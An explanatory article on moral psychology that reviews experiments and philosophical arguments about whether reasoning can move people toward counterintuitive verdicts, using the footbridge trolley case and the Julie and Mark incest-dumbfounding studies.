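# Can Arguments Move People Toward Counterintuitive Moral Conclusions?

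## What would show that an argument changed someone's moral judgment?

Moral philosophers sometimes argue for conclusions that most people find repellent, and over the past 25 years psychologists have run experiments on how such arguments affect people. A standard example comes from the trolley problem, a set of imagined cases made famous by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The only way to save them is to push a large man off a footbridge over the track, so that his body stops the trolley and he dies. The repellent conclusion is that pushing him is permissible. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) reports that most people in a large web survey rejected it.

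The argument for pushing starts from a different case, in which a bystander can flip a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most people in the survey approved of flipping the switch. But one person dies and five live in both cases, so anyone who approves of flipping the switch and condemns pushing needs to explain the difference.

Physical contact is an obvious candidate for the moral difference between pushing the man and flipping the switch. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser had 332 people rate pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect, then asked them to justify the differences in their ratings. Participants rated pushing a man off a footbridge about one point worse, on a seven-point scale, than pulling a lever that dropped him off it. But people who could name contact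 as their reason were often unwilling to endorse it as morally valid. Intention is the other candidate, because the man's death on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect. Philosophers have examined that distinction at length, but fewer than a third of the justifications in the study gave an adequate reason for treating the two kinds of harm differently. According to the argument, if contact does not matter and the reader cannot explain why intention does, then pushing the man is as permissible as flipping the switch.

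A counterintuitive moral conclusion is a moral claim that most people in the group studied reject when they first hear it, before any argument. Whether a claim counts depends on the group. Most of the patients with frontotemporal dementia in one experiment endorsed the push, so the conclusion would not be counterintuitive among them. A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind quickly, without conscious reasoning. A verdict is a person's judgment that a particular act is right, wrong or permissible, however the person reached it.

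### Two accounts of what reasoning does

Psychologists disagree about how much reasoning contributes to verdicts, and the experiments on moral argument grew largely out of that disagreement.

In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed the social intuitionist model, which gives private reasoning a small part in moral judgment. On this model, a verdict usually arises as an intuition, with a feeling of approval or disapproval attached, and reasoning begins afterwards, as a search for support. Haidt compared the reasoner to a lawyer defending a client. In the extreme case, called moral dumbfounding, people keep a verdict while admitting that they can give no reason for it.

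Other people's arguments can still have an effect in this model, which is the "social" part of it. One person's reasons may trigger a new intuition in the listener, who then sees the act as better or worse. Learning that a friend has reached a verdict can do the same, even without any reasons. Haidt also allowed for two routes that a person can take alone. One is to reason to a verdict by force of logic, which he expected to be rare and to happen mainly where the first intuition is weak. The other is to imagine being in someone else's position, which may produce a competing intuition.

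The model implies that an argument persuades through the intuitions it triggers, so a gripping story may persuade better than a valid proof. Haidt expected argument to achieve little between people who start with strong, opposing intuitions, and perhaps to drive them further apart, but he expected some convergence if one of them had no strong intuition to begin with. He also thought an argument might succeed only superficially, producing a "dual attitude" in which someone states the verdict that the reasoning supports but still has the old intuition. He considered the model a plausible alternative to the then-dominant views that verdicts come from reasoning, and said it was not an established fact.

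Joshua Greene's dual-process model gives reflection a larger role. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) likened the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible. Manual mode is conscious reasoning from rules, which is slower but can handle unfamiliar problems. In the footbridge case, most people react emotionally to the thought of shoving a man to his death, and that reaction determines their judgment. Someone who approves of pushing him has overridden the reaction by counting lives. Greene therefore links controlled reasoning with utilitarian judgment, which is based on total consequences for everyone. He links automatic emotion with deontological judgment, which is based on rules or duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good.

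Some of the support for the dual-process model came from an experiment in which people answered hard dilemmas while monitoring a string of digits that scrolled across the screen. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments but did not significantly change the speed of deontological ones. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, accepts that the dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one and that the theory needs revision. He still holds, chiefly on evidence from patients with brain lesions, that two distinct processes are at work, one emotional and one rational. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes an experiment in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If reflection simply led to utilitarian verdicts, we would expect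 the opposite.

Greene's model explains where moral judgments come from, so applying it to persuasion requires an inference. If reflection can override a first reaction, an argument should work by giving people reasons to reflect on. A good argument should then be more persuasive than a bad one for the same conclusion, and the gap should widen when people have time and attention to think. Haidt's model gives no reason to expect this unless the better argument also triggers the stronger intuition. That could often happen, so evidence that people respond to the quality of reasons favours Greene's model without refuting Haidt's. The two models differ less than their slogans suggest, since both allow reasoning some causal role. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine challenged Haidt's account of that role, arguing from research in social cognition that reasoning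 can sometimes disrupt the automatic process that would otherwise have produced the judgment.

### Four things an argument might change

Suppose a researcher gives people the footbridge argument and something changes. It could be any of four things.

A shift is a change in a rating that may leave the person on the same side of the question, as when someone moves from "definitely wrong" to "probably wrong". A reversal is a change from one verdict to the opposite one. Changed behaviour is a change in what people do, such as what they buy or how much they give away. It needs to be measured separately because, as Haidt pointed out, moral action varies with moral emotion more than with moral reasoning. Acquiescence means going along with a verdict, or treating it as legitimate, without believing it. A juror who still thinks the man on the bridge was murdered, but joins the others in acquitting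 the person who pushed him, has acquiesced.

One of these outcomes can easily occur without another, and an average rating can hide the difference between a shift and a reversal. In an invented example, 100 people rate the push from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely permissible), with 4 as the midpoint. The table shows how many people choose each rating before any argument and after one of two imaginary arguments.

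| Rating | Before | After argument A | After argument B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.45 | 3.60 | 2.75 |
| People who reversed | – | 5 | 15 |

After Argument A, nearly everyone who condemned the push judges it less harshly. The average rating rises by 1.15 points, but only five people change sides. Three times as many people change sides after Argument B, even though it leaves most people's ratings unchanged and raises the average by only 0.30.

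Researchers usually express such differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around their average:

d = (average 1 − average 2) / standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. In the example, the standard deviation (pooled from the ratings before and after) is about 1.4 for argument A and 1.8 for argument B, so d is roughly 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large and 0.2 small. Anyone who saw only those two figures would pick A as the more persuasive argument, but would be wrong about which one reversed more judgments, because the formula doesn't take the scale's midpoint into account.

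The size of d also depends on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. In the paired scenarios of Cushman and colleagues, the difference between ratings of pushing a man and dropping him by lever had a d of 0.62. This is the average difference, 1.07, divided by 1.72, the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. In an experiment that compares two separate groups, the divisor is instead the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, so a d of 0.62 may not mean the same thing in both designs.

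### What can pass for the effect of an argument

Even a reversal does not show that the argument caused it, and several other things can produce the same mark on a rating scale.

- People may guess what the experimenter hopes to find, and oblige. A page of reasons in favour of pushing the man is a fairly broad hint.
- A vivid image or a change of mood may do the work. In their review of the dual-process evidence, Cushman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had just watched a short comedy sketch were more willing to endorse the push than people who had watched a neutral clip. The comedy gave them no reason to think differently about trolleys.
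- The text may contain new facts. Someone who learns how a farm treats its pigs can change her verdict on bacon while all her moral principles stay as they were. That is a respectable way to change one's mind, but it is weak evidence that a moral argument succeeded.
- Social pressure can move people before they hear a single reason. Haidt cites an experiment in which people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner, and knew the partner's view, stated opinions closer to that view before the conversation began.
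- Deference, which is adopting a verdict because of who or what gave it, looks just like acceptance of the reasons when all the researcher has is a number from 1 to 7.

The rating might also have changed without the argument. In one study, 288 people, nearly all of them British, rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later without being given an argument in between. On average, 49 per cent of the ratings changed, typically by almost two points on a seven-point scale. About 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, with a range of 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas. The correlation between the first and second ratings, called test-retest reliability, averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly. That is slightly below 0.70, the level conventionally considered adequate.

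There is little sign that these people had thought further about the dilemmas and changed their minds for good reasons. The researchers analysed third-round answers from 241 people. About 16 per cent of them said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, and this group accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals between the first two rounds. The odds of a reversal by the third round were about five times as high for verdicts that had already reversed between the first and second rounds as for those that had not. This instability does not seem to be peculiar to trolley cases, since Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as verdicts on dilemmas. Some of the reversals may be careless clicking rather than changes of mind, but they pose the same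 problem for anyone testing an argument.

### Why the comparison group matters

This is why an experiment on moral argument needs a randomly assigned control group that answers the same questions at the same times but does not read the argument. If 20 per cent of the readers reverse their judgment and 14 per cent of the control group do too, the argument accounts for about six percentage points. A researcher cannot reuse the 14 per cent from the dilemmas above, because the rate differs from case to case and presumably with the time between answers. A control group matters most in studies that follow only people who condemned the act at the outset. These people can reverse only toward approval, so a few will seem to have been persuaded even if the argument had no effect.

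What the control group reads matters too. If its members read nothing, the comparison accounts for unstable ratings but doesn't rule out most of the other rival explanations, since only the people who read the argument have received a hint about the desired answer. It is better for the control group to read a weak argument for the same conclusion, with the same source and facts and about the same vividness. The two groups then differ in argument strength, meaning how well the experimenters or independent raters judged the stated reasons to support the conclusion. If the strong argument still shifts ratings further toward the conclusion, the quality of its reasons is the most likely explanation.

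Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments that only compare separate groups cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by the wording or order of a question while the facts stay the same. The same limit applies to studies of arguments, because two group averages do not show which individuals changed sides. To count reversals, researchers have to ask each person before and after the argument. But people who have just committed themselves to an answer may stick to it to be consistent, and asking them twice makes it easier for them to guess what the study is about.

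## When is it reasonable to reject an argument because its conclusion seems wrong?

Someone can read the argument for pushing the man off the footbridge, find no fault in it, and still think that pushing him is wrong. To say whether that is stubbornness, we need some idea of how far a reasonable person would have moved. It helps to set the argument out line by line:

1. Flipping the switch is permissible.
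2. There is no morally relevant difference between flipping the switch and pushing the man.
3. If one act is permissible, any act that does not differ from it in a morally relevant way is permissible too.
4. Therefore, pushing the man is permissible.

The argument is valid, which means that its premises (the first three lines) cannot all be true if its conclusion is false. Anyone who accepts all three premises and denies the conclusion must therefore be wrong about something, but logic alone can't show what. One reader may give up the belief that pushing is wrong. Another may keep that belief and conclude that, since flipping the switch is not wrong, there must be a morally relevant difference between the two acts.

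### How much doubt the premises allow

Few people are certain of a moral premise, so it is more realistic to ask about their credence, meaning their degree of confidence on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, shows that doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the credence in it. Adams and Levine had earlier stated the same result as an elementary theorem of probability. In symbols, for a conclusion C and premises A₁ to Aₙ:

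credence in C ≥ 1 − [doubt about A₁ + … + doubt about Aₙ]

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false, which is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. Edgington illustrates the two-premise case with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, whose lengths of 0.9 and 0.8 represent the premises' probabilities of being true. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7, and the overlap represents the probability that both premises are true.

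Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.9 in each of the three footbridge premises. Her doubts add up to 0.3, so her credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.7. If it is 0.1, her beliefs are incoherent and she has to revise them. The table shows several ways she might do so.

| Response | Credence in the premises | Minimum for the conclusion | Her credence in the conclusion | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
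| Changes nothing | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | No |
| Accepts the conclusion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Doubts every premise more | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Rejects one premise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Compromises | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

The bound on how much a reader can consistently doubt the conclusion weakens as an argument gains premises. If a reader gives each of ten premises a probability of 0.9, the doubts add up to 1, and the reader is free to reject the conclusion outright. Edgington's extreme case is a lottery with a million tickets. Each premise of the form "this ticket won't win" is almost certain, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is practically certain to be false. A philosopher who reaches a repellent conclusion through a long chain of merely plausible steps may have given the reader very little reason to accept it.

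The bound also applies only when the premises entail the conclusion. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80 per cent sure that John will beat Sue can still consistently assign any probability to Mary beating Sue. Many moral arguments are loose analogies whose premises likewise don't entail their conclusions. They constrain a reader's confidence in the conclusion only if she also accepts a linking premise like the third one in the footbridge argument.

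Edgington regards precise credences as a useful idealisation, since few people could say whether they hold a belief at 0.8 or 0.85. But according to *Reasoning from uncertain premises* (1997), earlier studies had found that people hesitate to treat a conclusion as certain when a valid argument for it has a doubtful premise, and that they typically transfer the premises' uncertainty to the conclusion.

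### The Moorean reply

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a well-known reason for doubting an argument's premises instead of accepting its conclusion. Sceptics had argued that nobody can know whether physical objects exist. Moore replied that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed, and that he was more certain of this than of the sceptics' premises, so at least one of those premises had to be false.

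A Moorean about the footbridge case is surer that pushing is wrong than that all the premises of the argument for pushing are true. Suppose the argument is valid and has three premises, and her credence in its conclusion is 0.01. Her doubts about the premises must then total at least 0.99, as they would if she gave each premise a credence of 0.67. She doesn't need to know which premise is false, so people who keep a verdict they can't give reasons for aren't necessarily unreasonable. She also doesn't have to be surer of her verdict than of any single premise. Three premises that each deserve a credence of 0.9 may together deserve only 0.7, which is less than the 0.85 she might give her verdict.

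Lycan, defending Moore, lists the usual objections to this kind of reply: it begs the question, common sense has no special authority, the sceptic deserves a deeper answer, and Moore is being dogmatic. In ethics, the objection about authority is the hardest to answer. The Moorean can say that her opponent also starts from unproved premises, and she can avoid dogmatism by staying open to better ones. But her confidence may come from a source unrelated to moral truth. Huemer (2008) notes in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that many societies have accepted slavery. A slaveholder who was surer of his right to own people than of any premise in an abolitionist's argument could have given Moore's reply, and his beliefs would have been coherent.

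Philosophers also disagree about whether common sense has the advantage the Moorean needs. Thomas Kelly defends keeping our judgments about particular cases when they conflict with general principles. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against that view and against the idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones. Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails.

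### Reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a method that treats both moral principles and judgments about particular cases as open to revision. As Singer (2005) describes it in *Ethics and Intuitions*, we begin with our considered moral judgments and look for a plausible theory that fits them. If the fit is poor, we revise the theory or the judgments until they agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. The method is modeled on science, where a researcher may keep a good theory and discard a few conflicting observations as errors.

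Suppose a reader believes that we should minimise deaths, but can't accept pushing the man off the footbridge. She might add a rule against using a person merely as a means, which would condemn the push and allow the switch. But philosophers have devised another case, in which the switch sends the trolley round a loop where the large man is lying, and his body stops it before it reaches the five. This also uses him as a means, yet most people would approve of flipping the switch. If she agrees, she has to amend her rule, change her mind about the loop, or reconsider the push. She may reasonably choose whichever option requires the smallest change to what she already believes.

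Singer objects to this conservatism. A scientific theory has to explain our observations because they are evidence about a world that exists independently of us. But a moral theory is supposed to answer the question "What ought we to do?", and Singer sees no reason why the right answer must match what we already think. Many people's views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia, for instance, may be left over from a Christianity they no longer believe in.

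Norman Daniels proposes a "wide" reflective equilibrium, which also considers arguments about where our moral judgments came from and whether we should trust them. Singer accepts this version if it allows us to reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks the method then becomes almost empty. That seems too harsh. A method of weighing all the evidence can be right even if it isn't distinctive, and *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues that we needn't reject reflective equilibrium entirely. The important question is then how much the origins of a moral judgment should count against it.

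### Do the origins of an intuition discredit it?

Singer thinks the origins of a moral intuition can matter a great deal to whether we should trust it. He argues that for most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing, so they evolved strong emotional reactions to such violence. Railway switches are too recent to have had this effect. On his account, we recoil from pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others, but not from flipping a switch to divert it toward one person, because only the push resembles something our ancestors might have faced. Singer sees no moral significance in that resemblance and concludes that there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

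This is a debunking argument, which explains a belief by causes unrelated to whether it is true. Singer took his psychological evidence from Greene's early brain scans. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms such as the push, and the minority who approved of such harms took longer to answer. Singer interpreted the delay as reason overcoming emotion, but stressed that the results were preliminary. The timing evidence looks weaker now that Greene has dropped the contrast between fast and slow processes. The scans also don't show whether the evolutionary story is true. Even if emotion produces the verdict, it may be tracking something important. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites Woodward and Allman (2007) for the view that emotional intuitions are benign short-cuts.

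A more serious difficulty is that debunking may also undercut the premises. Singer is confident that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, but this belief could be an intuition too. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have produced it, because natural selection gave us little concern for strangers as such. He compares it with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view … of the Universe".

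This may protect the belief that five deaths are worse than one, but the argument for pushing also needs the premise that nothing else about the two cases matters. Huemer points out that Singer relies on intuition when he dismisses physical distance as morally irrelevant, and the same goes for anyone who dismisses physical contact. Singer's case for famine relief has a similar weakness. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) explains that it relies on the verdict that a passer-by ought to save a drowning child even if his suit gets muddy. A child drowning in front of us is the kind of emergency our ancestors would have faced, so if an evolutionary origin discredits a verdict, it discredits this one too. According to Singer, Greene himself concluded in his doctoral dissertation that we should be sceptics about morality.

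Suppose a reader of the footbridge argument takes debunking seriously and raises her credence that pushing is permissible from 0.1 to 0.5. If she also lowers her credence in each premise from 0.9 to 0.8, the probability bound requires a credence of only 0.4 in the conclusion. Hers is already higher, so the argument doesn't require her to raise it further. Debunking has made her unsure whether pushing is permissible, but it hasn't given her a reason to approve of it.

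### Distrusting some intuitions more than others

Huemer accepts that bias affects many of our moral intuitions, but he wants to discount them selectively. He distinguishes evidence that a belief is false from evidence that its source is unreliable. If I learn that evolution gave me my aversion to incest, I have a reason not to rely on it, but no evidence that incest is permissible. Any positive case for a moral conclusion has to come from other intuitions, so he needs a way to identify ones that deserve more trust.

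He would give little weight to intuitions that are specific to one culture or support its practices, that favour behaviour likely to spread our genes, or that serve our own interests. He would also look for a large set of intuitions that support one another. These tests count against some intuitions more than others. A meat-eater has an interest in rejecting the claim that animals matter morally, and a well-off person has an interest in rejecting a duty to give most of her money away. By contrast, hardly anyone has a personal stake in whether it is permissible to push a man off a footbridge.

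The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that any such sorting can succeed. If all our moral judgments are contaminated, she argues, so are the ones we use to check the others. Huemer replies with an example in which six witnesses to a robbery are interviewed separately. Four report different licence plates and two report the same one. The detective should believe the two who agree, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because two people are unlikely to report the same number by chance. But this reasoning only works if the witnesses haven't conferred. Our moral intuitions may agree because a shared evolutionary history or culture produced them all, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence.

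Huemer also tends to trust abstract principles more than verdicts on cases, because principles arouse less emotion and it is harder to see how evolution could have favoured them. But he concedes that people accept general principles too easily, because they picture only typical cases. For example, it sounds obvious that an effect would not have happened without its cause, but this is false if two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet kills him when the second would have killed him anyway. The best argument for the Moorean reply is that a repellent conclusion may likewise be the first sign that an attractive moral principle has an exception.

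Huemer makes an exception for formal principles, such as the rule that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. Suppose that in one act Ann loses one unit of welfare and Ben gains two, while in a second act Ben loses one and Ann gains two. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person to give another a slightly larger benefit, and might condemn both acts. Yet if we do both, Ann and Ben each end up one unit better off. Huemer thinks conflicts like this could eventually justify giving up some common-sense prohibitions, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. A defender of the prohibition could say that the second act is no longer wrong once we have done the first.

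### Reading resistance and persuasion in the data

If a study records only verdicts on the conclusion, researchers can't distinguish readers who ignored the argument from readers who came to doubt a premise. To do that, they need to ask about the premises too, before and after people read the argument. A reader who still has a credence of 0.9 in every premise and 0.1 in the conclusion has failed to respond to the argument, while one whose credence in each premise has dropped to 0.7 has responded to it, even though her verdict hasn't changed.

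Her new beliefs are coherent, but that doesn't make them reasonable. She may have doubted whichever premise was least convenient. One check is whether she also doubts that premise when it supports a conclusion she likes.

A reader can also respond reasonably to an argument without reversing their view. In the table, the reader who compromises goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and still thinks pushing is probably wrong. A group of such readers could show no reversals even if none of them were closed-minded.

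If people are moved just as readily by an equally good argument for the opposite view, their change of mind is poor evidence that the conclusion is true. Researchers also cannot infer how confident people are in a moral claim from their ratings on a seven-point scale of wrongness, because a person can be quite certain that an act is only slightly wrong. To apply the probability bound, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think each premise is to be true, and how likely they think the conclusion is.

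## Can arguments change verdicts on harmless taboo violations?

The best-known evidence that people hold on to moral verdicts despite good arguments against them comes from a story about incest. Julie and Mark are a brother and sister travelling in France during a college vacation. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide that having sex would be fun, or at least a new experience. She is already taking the pill, and he also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret brings them closer together. People who read the story are then asked whether it was OK for Julie and Mark to have sex.

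Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) asked 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia this question. They had written the story to block the usual objections to incest. An interviewer played devil's advocate with students who condemned the siblings, mainly arguing that nobody was harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. Students mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, then remembered that the siblings had used contraception. They predicted emotional damage, though the story rules it out. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was.

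*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 per cent of the students said the act was OK at the start of the interview and 32 per cent said so by the end, a net change of about four people in a group of 31. The other 68 per cent still condemned the siblings, and Haidt took their persistence as evidence for his social intuitionist model. On his account, a flash of revulsion had produced their verdict, so refuting their reasons did not change it.

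The rate of dumbfounding varies widely between stories. Haidt and Hersh (2001) used eight stories and found rates between 7 and 60 per cent, as Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) point out in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*. Some taboo stories provoke little condemnation. When Royzman and colleagues told 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania about a woman who cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with it, only 27 per cent called it morally wrong. Among those students, the conclusion that she did nothing wrong would not be counterintuitive. Incest is a better test because most people in every sample condemn it.

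People discussing these interviews tend to confuse the claim that arguments rarely reverse the verdict on Julie and Mark with the claim that people who keep the verdict have no reason for it. Most of the criticism concerns the second claim, but it also affects how we should understand the first, since someone with grounds for doubting a premise isn't ignoring the argument.

### Did the students have reasons after all?

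Set out like the footbridge argument, the devil's advocate's case has two premises:

1. An act that harms nobody is not wrong.
2. Julie and Mark harmed nobody.
3. Therefore, Julie and Mark did nothing wrong.

A student who doubts either premise can coherently go on condemning the siblings. Royzman and colleagues tested both premises, beginning with the second.

They asked 24 undergraduates to read the story and rate how believable they found four of its assurances, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83). They were much less convinced that the siblings would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four assurances at 40 or below.

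Haidt could reply that the devil's advocate is there to remove these doubts. So the researchers repeated the interview with 28 students, telling those who disapproved that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Of the 21 students who disapproved, 19 heard this counter-argument, and none reversed their verdict. The average number of reasons they cited fell from about 2 to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

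Although that looks like a clear case of dumbfounding, all 21 said no when the interviewer asked at the end whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Seventeen had given answers that conflicted with this, and when the interviewer pointed out the conflict, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Some couldn't explain why they had. Most said that they had felt pressure to drop those reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

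The students even withdrew reasons that the counter-argument didn't refute. Someone who condemns drunk driving doesn't have to take that back when a drunk driver gets home safely, because the objection is to the risk. Likewise, even if no harm occurred, a student could object that the siblings might have hurt each other, or that incest breaks a moral rule. Seventeen students gave such reasons, and 15 of them withdrew at least one after hearing that no harm had occurred. The interview changed what students were willing to say much more than what they believed.

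For their third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. In the first survey, 68 per cent said that the act was not OK. Four weeks later, the researchers asked the students whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt, or wrong even if nobody does. Forty-two per cent chose the second view and so rejected the first premise. When asked why, most of them cited bad consequences on a larger scale. Someone who thinks families would suffer if the taboo weakened won't be persuaded by hearing that two siblings broke it without harm.

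Only 14 of the 53 students accepted both premises, and 10 of those 14 had already said that the act was OK. Among the other 39 students, about seven had said it was OK. This is roughly what we would expect if verdicts depended on whether people accepted the premises.

That left four students who accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion. The researchers interviewed them and pointed out the inconsistency if they didn't resolve it themselves. One reversed her verdict. Another gave up the view that only harmful acts are wrong. A third explained that he had been reporting society's norm and didn't personally condemn the siblings. The fourth kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the inconsistency, which made him the only one of the 53 students counted as dumbfounded.

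The weak point in this interpretation is that it may have cause and effect reversed. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from wrongness, so that a student first condemns the siblings and then concludes that they are bound to suffer for it. The belief in harm would still be sincere and would still be a reason. But arguing against it might achieve very little, because the student would keep inferring harm from the verdict.

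### The risk of harm

People can also accept that the siblings came to no harm but still object that they risked it. Stanley and colleagues tested this explanation with a milder version of the story, in which Julie and Mark are first cousins, and with a story about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a corpse that was about to be cremated. Among 238 American adults, those who thought harm had been more likely judged the acts more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer.

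In a second sample of 205, the same researchers found that judgments of wrongness in the cousins case correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). In the semester-long study by Royzman and colleagues, however, disgust no longer predicted the verdict once the analysis accounted for whether students believed that the siblings' relationship would survive. Since disgust, perceived risk and condemnation rise and fall together, correlations like these cannot show which one causes the others.

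Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Stanley and colleagues randomly assigned 636 people to read one of two kinds of list after the story. One list gave three ways the act could have caused harm, such as a failure of the birth control. The other gave three irrelevant ways events could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. People who read about possible harms rated the cousins 5.04 on average on a seven-point scale of wrongness, compared with 4.57 in the other group (d = 0.23). For Jennifer, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11 (d = 0.29).

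So pointing out a reason can shift verdicts on taboo acts. But these people shifted toward the verdict most people already favour, which ought to be easier than shifting away from it. The experiment also doesn't show whether they had been thinking about risk before the researchers brought it up.

### A stricter count of the dumbfounded

McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that you based your judgment on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach with people, Pat says "Yeah exactly!", though the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. Similarly, a student who ticks a box saying that the siblings' relationship would suffer may not have thought about that when she condemned them.

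They also object to how Royzman and colleagues reduced the number of dumbfounded students from four to one. Royzman's team pointed out the students' inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers, which is itself a form of social pressure. If pressure in an interview can lead people to say they have no reasons, it can also lead them to change their answers so that they seem consistent.

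McHugh and colleagues therefore moved the procedure online. People read the original sibling story, rated the act from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right), and explained their rating in their own words. They then read replies to the common objections and chose one of three statements: that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers classified anyone who chose the last statement as dumbfounded.

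McHugh and colleagues then had to decide which participants to exclude for having a reason for their verdict. Royzman and colleagues had excluded everyone who endorsed either of two principles when asked, one about harm and one about breaking norms. McHugh and colleagues excluded people only if they had also given that principle as a reason in their own words. In two of the three studies, they added a test for the harm principle, asking whether boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general were wrong too. The table shows how many people counted as dumbfounded under each rule.

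| Who counts | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Only people who endorsed neither principle | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Plus people who endorsed a principle but hadn't given it as a reason | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| Plus people who didn't apply the harm principle consistently | – | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

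McHugh and colleagues have good evidence that the principles people endorse are a poor guide to the reasons for their verdicts. Across the three studies, 183 people said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, yet more than half of them also endorsed a principle that was supposed to explain why people condemn it.

Their own tests have problems too. The boxing question seems too demanding, because someone can think it is acceptable for boxers to risk their own health and still object to siblings who risk damaging their family. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people might hold narrower principles of this kind. Asking people to state their reasons unprompted is fairer, but Stanley and colleagues note that people often struggle to put a reason into words, particularly on a subject they have rarely discussed. Dumbfounding probably does occur, but perhaps in no more than a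 fifth of people, and the exact share depends on what we count as having a reason.

### How many people changed their verdict?

In all three studies by McHugh and colleagues, people's average rating of the act moved slightly toward approval after they read the replies to their objections, by between 0.1 and 0.3 points on the seven-point scale (d = 0.08 to 0.16). Of the 545 people across the three studies who initially condemned the act, only seven later rated it as morally right, and another 34 moved to neutral.

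Whether the 34 count as reversals depends on what the argument was meant to show. The devil's advocate claims only that what Julie and Mark did wasn't wrong, and "morally right" is an odd description of it even for someone who has no objection. If a neutral answer counts as accepting that claim, 41 of the 545 reversed their verdict, or 7.5 per cent. Everyone in these studies read the counter-arguments, so we can't tell how many of the 41 would have changed their answer without them.

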